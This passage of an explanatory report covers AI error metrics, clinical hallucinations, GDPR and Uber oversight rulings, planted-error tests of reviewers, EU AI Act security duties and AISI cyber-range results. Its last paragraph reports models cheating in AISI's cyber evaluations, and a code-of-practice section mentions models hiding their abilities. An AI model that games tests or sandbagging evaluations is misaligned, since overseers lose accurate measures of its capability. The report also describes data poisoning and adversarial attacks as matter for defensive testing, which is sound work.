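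Severity also doesn't cover how easily a reader would notice the mistake. Bednarczyk et al. (2026) adapted a method from safety engineering to score each type of error in a clinical summary for how often it occurs, how much harm it could do and how hard it is to detect. A plausible but wrong dose is more dangerous than a note that describes a man as pregnant, which is fairly safe because any reader will see the mistake.

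### Why the best-informed models can look the worst

The choice of denominator matters just as much in tests of general-purpose models. The research firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain the method. The model has no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. Another AI model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

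incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In late 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, but this does not mean that 59% of its answers were false. Only one model answered more of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

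Three imaginary models, each answering 100 questions, show how this can happen.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Incorrect share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12/20 = 60% | 12% |
| B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 12/60 = 20% | 12% |
| C | 40 | 36 | 24 | 36/60 = 60% | 36% |

Models A and B give the same number of false answers, but A's hallucination rate is three times as high because A answers more questions correctly. Models A and C have the same hallucination rate, but C gives three times as many false answers.

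Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 resembles model A. It leads the test with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score (percentage correct minus percentage incorrect) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% incorrectly, giving a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

A buyer needs both figures. The hallucination rate is useful for a legal assistant that will often get questions it cannot answer, because it shows whether the assistant will say so. The incorrect share shows how many false answers to expect, but only for questions as hard as those in the test. Neither figure predicts how often a model will misstate a patient record it has been given.

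Developers' own tests can be harder to interpret. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra to show that the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the accompanying technical report didn't give the number of test items. The margin of error around 4.2% would be nearly two percentage points either way with 500 items, but about 0.2 points with 50,000. Under the Texas settlement, Pieces would have to publish its method alongside such a figure.

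### What the technical controls achieve

Developers use four main controls against hallucination, and the evidence for each is uneven.

Retrieval software searches a trusted collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's instructions. This can supply facts the model lacks, but it cannot ensure the model uses them correctly. In experiments by Asgari and colleagues, GPT-4 invented details even when it had the full transcript.

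Retrieval can also make errors easier to find. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested software that first answers set questions from the records of heart failure patients, then writes a summary with links to the source documents. In a small trial, physicians often reviewed records faster with these summaries and were no less accurate, but this does not show that the software produced fewer hallucinations.

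A similar design failed in one of the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, who told the model to extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. The 25 notes had 25 major hallucinations, compared with four in an experiment that skipped this step. A control that seems likely to help can therefore make the output worse, and its developer will not know without counting errors before and after adding it.

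The second control is software that splits a summary into separate statements, looks for support for each one in the record and flags those without it. In the Amherst study, Mendel's checking software found hallucinations that human experts had missed, but it also tended to overestimate their number. Too many false alarms use up reviewers' time and may lead them to ignore the flags. Simple rules may help with predictable errors. In the stroke reports, for example, comparing "left" and "right" in the summary with the original could catch many of the mistakes about which side a vessel was on.

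Dividing the work among several AI agents has also reduced errors. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested this for recommending stroke treatment, which is harder than summarising. The average hallucination rate fell from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. The remaining rates are far too high for anyone to use the recommendations unchecked.

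The third control is to have the model abstain when it is unsure. Asgari and colleagues added an "unknown" label for missing information to their instructions, among other changes. Major hallucinations in 25 notes fell from four to one, and major omissions from 24 to ten. The counts are small, and the new label may not explain the improvement. AA-Omniscience gives every model the same instruction to abstain when unsure, yet the rates range from 4% to 59%, so an instruction alone is not dependable. A model can also avoid false answers by refusing questions it could have answered correctly.

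Human review is the last control and the most expensive. It can correct errors that the software misses, but the Amherst result shows that even experts who are looking for errors overlook some. A hospital can combine the controls, but it should not calculate their combined success rate as if they failed independently. A subtly wrong dose may get past both the checking software and the doctor because it looks plausible.

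### Accuracy as a right of the person described

An error rate measures how a product performs on average, and the accuracy figure that Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires does much the same. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is concerned with the accuracy of each individual's data. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. If an AI summary wrongly recorded that a patient in Lisbon had epilepsy, the patient could demand a correction even if the software made only one such error in a million summaries.

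This right is much harder to apply to a language model than to a hospital record. Staff can easily find and edit the record, but the model generates its statements anew each time and has no separate entry for each person. The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested this problem with two complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date.

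The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far more serious error. ChatGPT gave Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, a false account in which he had murdered two of his children, mixed with true details about his family and home town. The group argued that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. That argument is persuasive for a claim like this one, because readers can't tell from such a warning which details are false.

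Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, after an investigation that began in 2023. The authority said mainly that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it. The authority also cited an unreported data breach and weak age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. Even after an appeal, a case on those grounds would not establish how accurate a chatbot must be about the people it describes.

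The GDPR sets no maximum hallucination rate, and a regulator could uphold a complaint like Holmen's without measuring one. It would need to establish that the statement was false and decide whether the company had taken every reasonable step to prevent or correct it. But people can complain only about errors they discover. Holmen found his by asking ChatGPT about himself, whereas a patient may never see the summary their doctor is using.

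## Uber's driver deactivations: when human oversight counts

The GDPR also limits the decisions that software may make about people on its own. Four Uber drivers relied on that limit in court after the company permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed every case. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the drivers because Uber had not shown that the review was more than a formality.

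### Decisions made "solely" by software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing a driver's account has both kinds of effect, since it ends a contract and cuts off income. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. The company must then provide safeguards, including a way for the person to get human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

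Most disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. If any human involvement were enough to take a decision outside the article, a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to approve automated decisions without reviewing them. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this in their guidelines. As Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, the human involvement must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

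### The reviewers in Kraków

Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków investigated each warning, and that its protocols called for staff to consider facts beyond what the software supplied. Two employees had to agree before the company closed an account.

The Amsterdam District Court accepted in 2021 that this was "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court had not examined any reviews. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers had not contested Uber's description, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven. In a separate case that year, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, but Uber had not appeared to defend itself. We can learn little from either judgment about what the reviewers did.

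On appeal, the drivers disputed Uber's account, so Uber needed evidence. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the company never explained how its staff had influenced the decisions on the three drivers who won, and that the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted them or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding what to do. Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

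The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made human involvement plausible enough for the court. An interview is fairly weak evidence, since the interviewer may already have made up their mind. But the court only had to decide whether a person had really taken part, not whether that person had judged the driver correctly.

The court's reasoning suggests that a company should keep notes of what each reviewer examined, records of contact with the driver, and a count of how often reviewers rejected the software's warning. The Dutch data protection authority has since written guidance on meaningful human intervention. The final version, from July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.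 In the draft, the regulator had argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted.

The three drivers also won the right to an explanation. Uber had refused to give one, arguing that fraudsters and competitors could exploit the details. The court held that protecting trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. In its rulings that day on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, it expected the companies to disclose the main factors behind a decision and roughly how much each one counted. In October 2023 the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to explain two of the deactivations, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The District Court found the explanation to a third driver sufficient, as Silicon Republic's *Uber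 fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports.

Metikoš objects that the court confined this right to fully automated decisions. A company that adds a genuine reviewer avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain, even if the decision rests mostly on the software's output. The fourth driver, for example, lost on both points. Article 86 of the EU AI Act narrows this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of many decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice.

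### When the decision follows the score

Eight months after the Amsterdam ruling, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case in which one company ran the software and another employed the person involved. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision.

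The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had to ask for an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

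The ruling gives legal weight to how closely outcomes follow scores. A regulator can measure this without watching anyone work, by counting how often the outcome departs from the score. The court did not say how close the link must be. A lender that refuses 99% of low scorers surely draws strongly on the score, but a refusal rate of 80% would be open to argument. The court also did not rule on reviewers inside the company that runs the software, although the same reasoning would count against a team that nearly always agrees with the software.

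### A fine for having no reviewer at all

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began when more than 170 French drivers complained to the French regulator, CNIL, through a human rights group. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

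Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying 126 were deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years, deactivations for other reasons and the temporary fraud suspensions. The decision is less useful than the 2023 ruling for companies that employ human reviewers, because it found no human involvement and so does not show how much would have been enough.

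Drivers are now also challenging automated pay, as Booth reported in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (2026). A foundation acting for drivers in seven countries argues in the summons (WIE International, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*) that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets the driver's pay for each ride and chooses who is offered it. Economists hired by the foundation estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The data came from drivers' access requests, and drivers who suspect they are losing money may be more likely to make them. No company could have staff review every fare, so Uber will need one of Article 22's exceptions if the court finds that fares affect drivers significantly enough for the article to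 apply.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions for automated decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that a company could then automate a decision even if a human alternative were available. For account closures, though, the EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter than Article 22. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

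### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a particular person, while Article 14 of the AI Act governs the design of the system. Article 14 will apply to software that helps decide whether to end a worker's contract, because Annex III lists that use under employment.

The provider must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

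The text reproduced by Eduverse lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to a tool that flags drivers for fraud. The tests in the last column are suggestions and do not come from the Act.

| Overseers must be able to | What the provider could supply | How someone could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot faults | Figures on how often its flags are wrong, and for which trips | Feed it faulty location data and time how long staff take to notice |
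| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and on-screen reminders | Plant wrong flags and count how many staff reject |
| Interpret the output correctly | The trips and rules behind each flag | Ask staff what a given score means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that restores the account | Restore an account and check that the driver can work |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A switch that halts automatic blocks | Use it at a busy hour and look for accounts blocked afterwards |

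Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A hospital or employer that buys a system can't leave oversight to its supplier. Uber, which writes its own software, would have the duties of both provider and deployer.

Article 14 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

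Uber said its procedure also included two people, but this did not help it in court. Like combined controls on hallucination, two reviewers help less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 40% of false matches, both will confirm 16% (0.4 × 0.4) when they judge independently, but closer to 40% when the second tends to agree with the first.

The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, a mild duty that a slide in a training course might satisfy. On a stricter reading, the provider should also test oversight, because Article 14 calls for systems that people can oversee "effectively" and Article 9 requires testing, against thresholds set in advance, to ensure that a system complies with this part of the Act. But the provider usually doesn't employ the overseers, so its test would show only that suitable staff could catch errors under suitable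 conditions.

### Planting errors in the queue

Every check on oversight in the list by Buscemi and colleagues is a process control, so an assessor who used it could have approved Uber's arrangements. Uber's staff had protocols, the power to keep an account open and a rule that two of them must agree. Even the number of flags that reviewers reject is limited evidence of whether oversight works. If they upheld 9,980 of 10,000 flags, the software might be very accurate, or the reviewers might be approving almost everything it flags.

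To tell these apart, a tester can plant cases with known answers, as in the earlier example of benefit claims. Suppose a ride-hailing company prepares 200 files from old cases that it has since settled beyond reasonable doubt. The driver was honest in 100 and had committed fraud in the other 100. The tester removes the names, attaches a fraud flag to every file and adds them to the normal queue over two months. Reviewers don't know which files are planted and keep their usual workload and deadlines. The planted files are not linked to active drivers, so nobody's account is at risk.

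The fraudulent files are there because a reviewer who cleared everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. A second group of reviewers gets the same files without the flags, mixed with ordinary accounts, so that the tester can see what the flag itself does to their judgement. The results might look like this:

| | Reviewers who see the flag | Reviewers who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Honest drivers cleared, out of 100 | 62 | 85 |
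| Fraudulent drivers caught, out of 100 | 92 | 80 |

The flag helps reviewers catch fraud, but it also leads them to wrongly judge 23 more of every 100 honest drivers as fraudulent. This increase directly measures automation bias. With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain.

If the software flags 10,000 drivers a year and 1,000 of them are honest, reviewers who clear 62% of the honest drivers will wrongly close 380 accounts. If they cleared 90%, they would wrongly close 100. A company or regulator could set an acceptance threshold by deciding how many wrongful closures it would tolerate. The 62% result fails a 90% threshold, since its confidence interval runs from about 52% to 71%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, reviewers would need to clear at least 96 of the 100 honest drivers.

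Airports have long used this method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A tester who plants too many errors will make the reviewers look better than they are, because people miss rare items more often than common ones. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for an object on a cluttered screen missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the pictures, but 30% of the time when it appeared in one in a hundred. In the example, planted files should be a small share of the queue, which is why the test takes two months.

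As with planted errors in medical summaries, the planted files must resemble the software's real mistakes. The deployer should repeat the test when the software, workload or staff changes.

### What experiments have found

Radiologists did badly in a test of this kind. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, the suggested category was wrong for 12. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the very experienced. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a commercial product's should be, so these radiologists had more reason than usual to be suspicious.

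*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined hiring and lending choices made by about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair, some from one that discriminated by gender, and others had no AI. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

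A person who sees one application at a time has little chance of noticing that a system favours men, which helps explain this result. Even without AI, the professionals' choices in the experiment were not perfectly fair, because their own biases affected them.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

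A reviewer who is less accurate than the software may therefore reject its good decisions as well as its bad ones. But most of these experiments measured average accuracy, and a reviewer may still be worth having to catch rare, serious errors, or because a wrongly accused driver needs someone to talk to. The studies also predate June 2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's. With stronger AI, human review would lower accuracy on more tasks.

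Overseers may also lose the skills they need. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel during examinations. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

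The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. But if the effect is real, a hospital that tests its doctors only once, before it introduces the AI, will overestimate how well they can check the AI a year later.

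### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks such findings undermine the whole approach of requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on oversight that, on the evidence, people mostly cannot provide. He argues that this makes the policies worse than useless. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm. When the algorithm does harm, the front-line worker who failed to stop it gets the blame, which makes it harder to hold the agency and the vendor responsible for choosing and building the system.

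Uber's conduct partly supports this argument. The company used its reviewers as a legal defence, which worked for two years until the appeal court asked for evidence and rejected it. This suggests that an oversight rule is less likely to protect a bad system when the company has to prove that the oversight is real.

Green's critics reply that most overseers in these studies worked under poor conditions, and that better conditions would improve the results. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) provides some evidence for this. In this laboratory study, 24 people ran a simulated plant with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced its failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. This supports the use of planted errors, which can train reviewers as well as test them, and is a reason not to rely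 on the "awareness" that Article 14 calls for.

Interface design can help too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos used 199 participants to test three designs meant to make people think for themselves. One made users decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but they did not eliminate it. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that wants quick decisions and satisfied staff will be tempted to remove these designs.

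Management determines how much time and authority reviewers have. A reviewer with ninety seconds per file cannot call the driver, and one whose manager questions every reversal will soon stop overturning deactivations. The Platform Work Directive addresses the second problem by protecting reviewers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, including when they override the software.

These replies show that oversight can improve, which is consistent with Green's argument. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. That seems right for decisions as serious as ending someone's income, and the planted-error test is easy enough to run that the demand is reasonable. The AI Act requires less. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers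 must describe their oversight measures before they first use a high-risk system, but they don't have to show that the measures catch any errors.

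## Security testing of AI under EU law

Security tests look for mistakes that someone could cause an AI system to make on purpose. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the Act doesn't specify which tests would prove this.

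### The attacks that Article 15(5) names

The article lists four kinds of attack and "model flaws", which covers other weaknesses. Providers must take measures against them "where appropriate", so a filter built from hand-written rules needs no defence against poisoned training data. The tests in the last column are suggestions.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
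| Data poisoning | Tampers with the data from which the model learns | The share of planted bad items that the provider's checks miss, and how far they change the model's behaviour |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a ready-made component that the provider builds on | Whether the component behaves differently from a trusted version |
| Adversarial examples | Gives the finished system an input built to cause an error | How often such inputs succeed, for a stated kind of attacker |
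| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts secret information, such as training data | How many planted secrets the testers recover |

Adversarial examples are the likeliest threat to a CV-screening tool, because every applicant controls an input and gains from a higher score. Suppose testers find that a doctored CV fools the tool once in 100 attempts. The provider could truthfully advertise that the tool resists 99% of attacks. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 doctored CVs succeeds is

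1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from each failure. A test report should therefore state how many attempts the testers made, how long they had, how skilled they were and how much they knew about the system. Without those details, a buyer can't tell whether the tool would withstand a determined attacker or only a careless one.

Data poisoning is hard to detect by sampling. Research by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested in 2025 that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. If a few poisoned items are enough, a random sample of 4,000 will almost certainly miss them, as it would miss the illegal images in LAION-5B. A provider learns more by adding 100 harmless, marked items to a copy of its dataset and counting how many its filters remove.

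A poisoned model may behave normally until it receives a particular input, so good results on ordinary inputs are weak evidence that it has not been poisoned. Process controls are therefore more useful than usual, because a record of who made the component and a check that nobody has altered it since can rule out some attacks that testing would miss.

To test confidentiality, the provider can add invented personal records to the training data and ask testers to extract them. It should also keep a similar set out of the data for comparison. If testers recover three of the 100 records that were included and none of the 100 that were left out, they probably extracted those three from the model rather than guessing them.

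### How often providers must repeat the tests

The high-risk rules set no interval for repeating any of these tests. Article 9 requires testing as appropriate during development and in any case before sale. Under Article 17, the provider must state in its written procedures how often it will test before, during and after development, but it chooses the frequency. A substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, but a newly discovered attack can make even an unmodified system less secure.

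The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security throughout its support period, which is normally at least five years. A single test before sale would not count as regular, but testing every month or every two years could. If a provider tests annually and releases a minor update every month, 11 of the year's 12 versions will reach customers without a new security test.

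The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's first high-risk rules. Where both laws cover a product, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover software offered purely as an online service, so it would require regular tests of a CV tool that employers install but might not if the same tool were offered on a website. Medical devices, cars and aircraft have their own rules.

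The harmonised standard on cybersecurity could be more specific. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists the draft, prEN 18282, as open for public consultation until 30 July 2026. The European Commission asked for a standard that covers attacks on AI, such as data poisoning, as well as ordinary attacks on the computers that run it. Providers can't rely on the standard until the Commission cites the final text. It would make more sense to require a new test after events such as a model update or the publication of a new attack, with a maximum gap between tests, than to set a fixed interval, because some systems change far more often than others.

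### Stricter duties for the most capable models

The AI Act sets extra requirements for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

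Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the results. Adversarial testers try to make the model do something dangerous so that the provider can reduce the risk. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it. This protection matters because a thief with a full copy of the model could remove its safeguards.

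Article 55 sets no schedule for retesting. The detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter must define measurable levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable. Their evaluations should try to draw out everything a realistic attacker could get from the model, and guard against the model hiding its abilities. They must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including non-state outsiders and the company's own staff, and then check that it stops them. They must also divide responsibility for managing risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code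 of Practice* (2026) interprets this duty in detail.

Qualified outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model. A company can do without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable in a young market, but it weakens the check on the risks that few people know how to test.

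The code also sets deadlines:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Review the company's safety and security framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think it inadequate |
| Update the report on a company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
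| Report a death | 10 days |
| Report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Update the authorities on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks |
| Send a final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving it |

A company can skip the six-month update to its report if, for example, the model's abilities and uses haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month. It must update the report sooner if new evidence materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. This trigger is sensible, but the company is the first to judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

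### How quickly a security result goes out of date

AISI's 2026 results, which come from testing models as attackers rather than as targets, show how much can change in this field in six months. They matter for the systems that Article 15(5) covers because a defence that stopped attackers in April may not stop those in December.

AISI's hardest tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems. The newest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed standard defensive practices and planted no attack route.

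| Report | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
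| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Before April, no model had completed The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit for each run, so an attacker with a bigger budget might have done better with the same model.

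The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since samples of ten often differ that much. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version improved. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a later version of the same model can change the institute's estimates. A yearly test tied to a model's name would miss such changes between versions.

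The same report estimates how long a task, measured by the time human experts need, a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight. At the February rate, the length of task grows by a factor of

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4

in six months and nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates are rough, partly because only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of those.

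The Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this range is at least 78% with 95% confidence.

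The test conditions limit what the result implies about real companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the range had automated defences but no security team to notice and respond to an attack. It was also smaller than most company networks. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI considers the results a minimum for what they can do.

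AISI reported in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that uses a shortcut may pass without the skill the test was meant to measure, so testers have to read the records of a run as well as count its successes.

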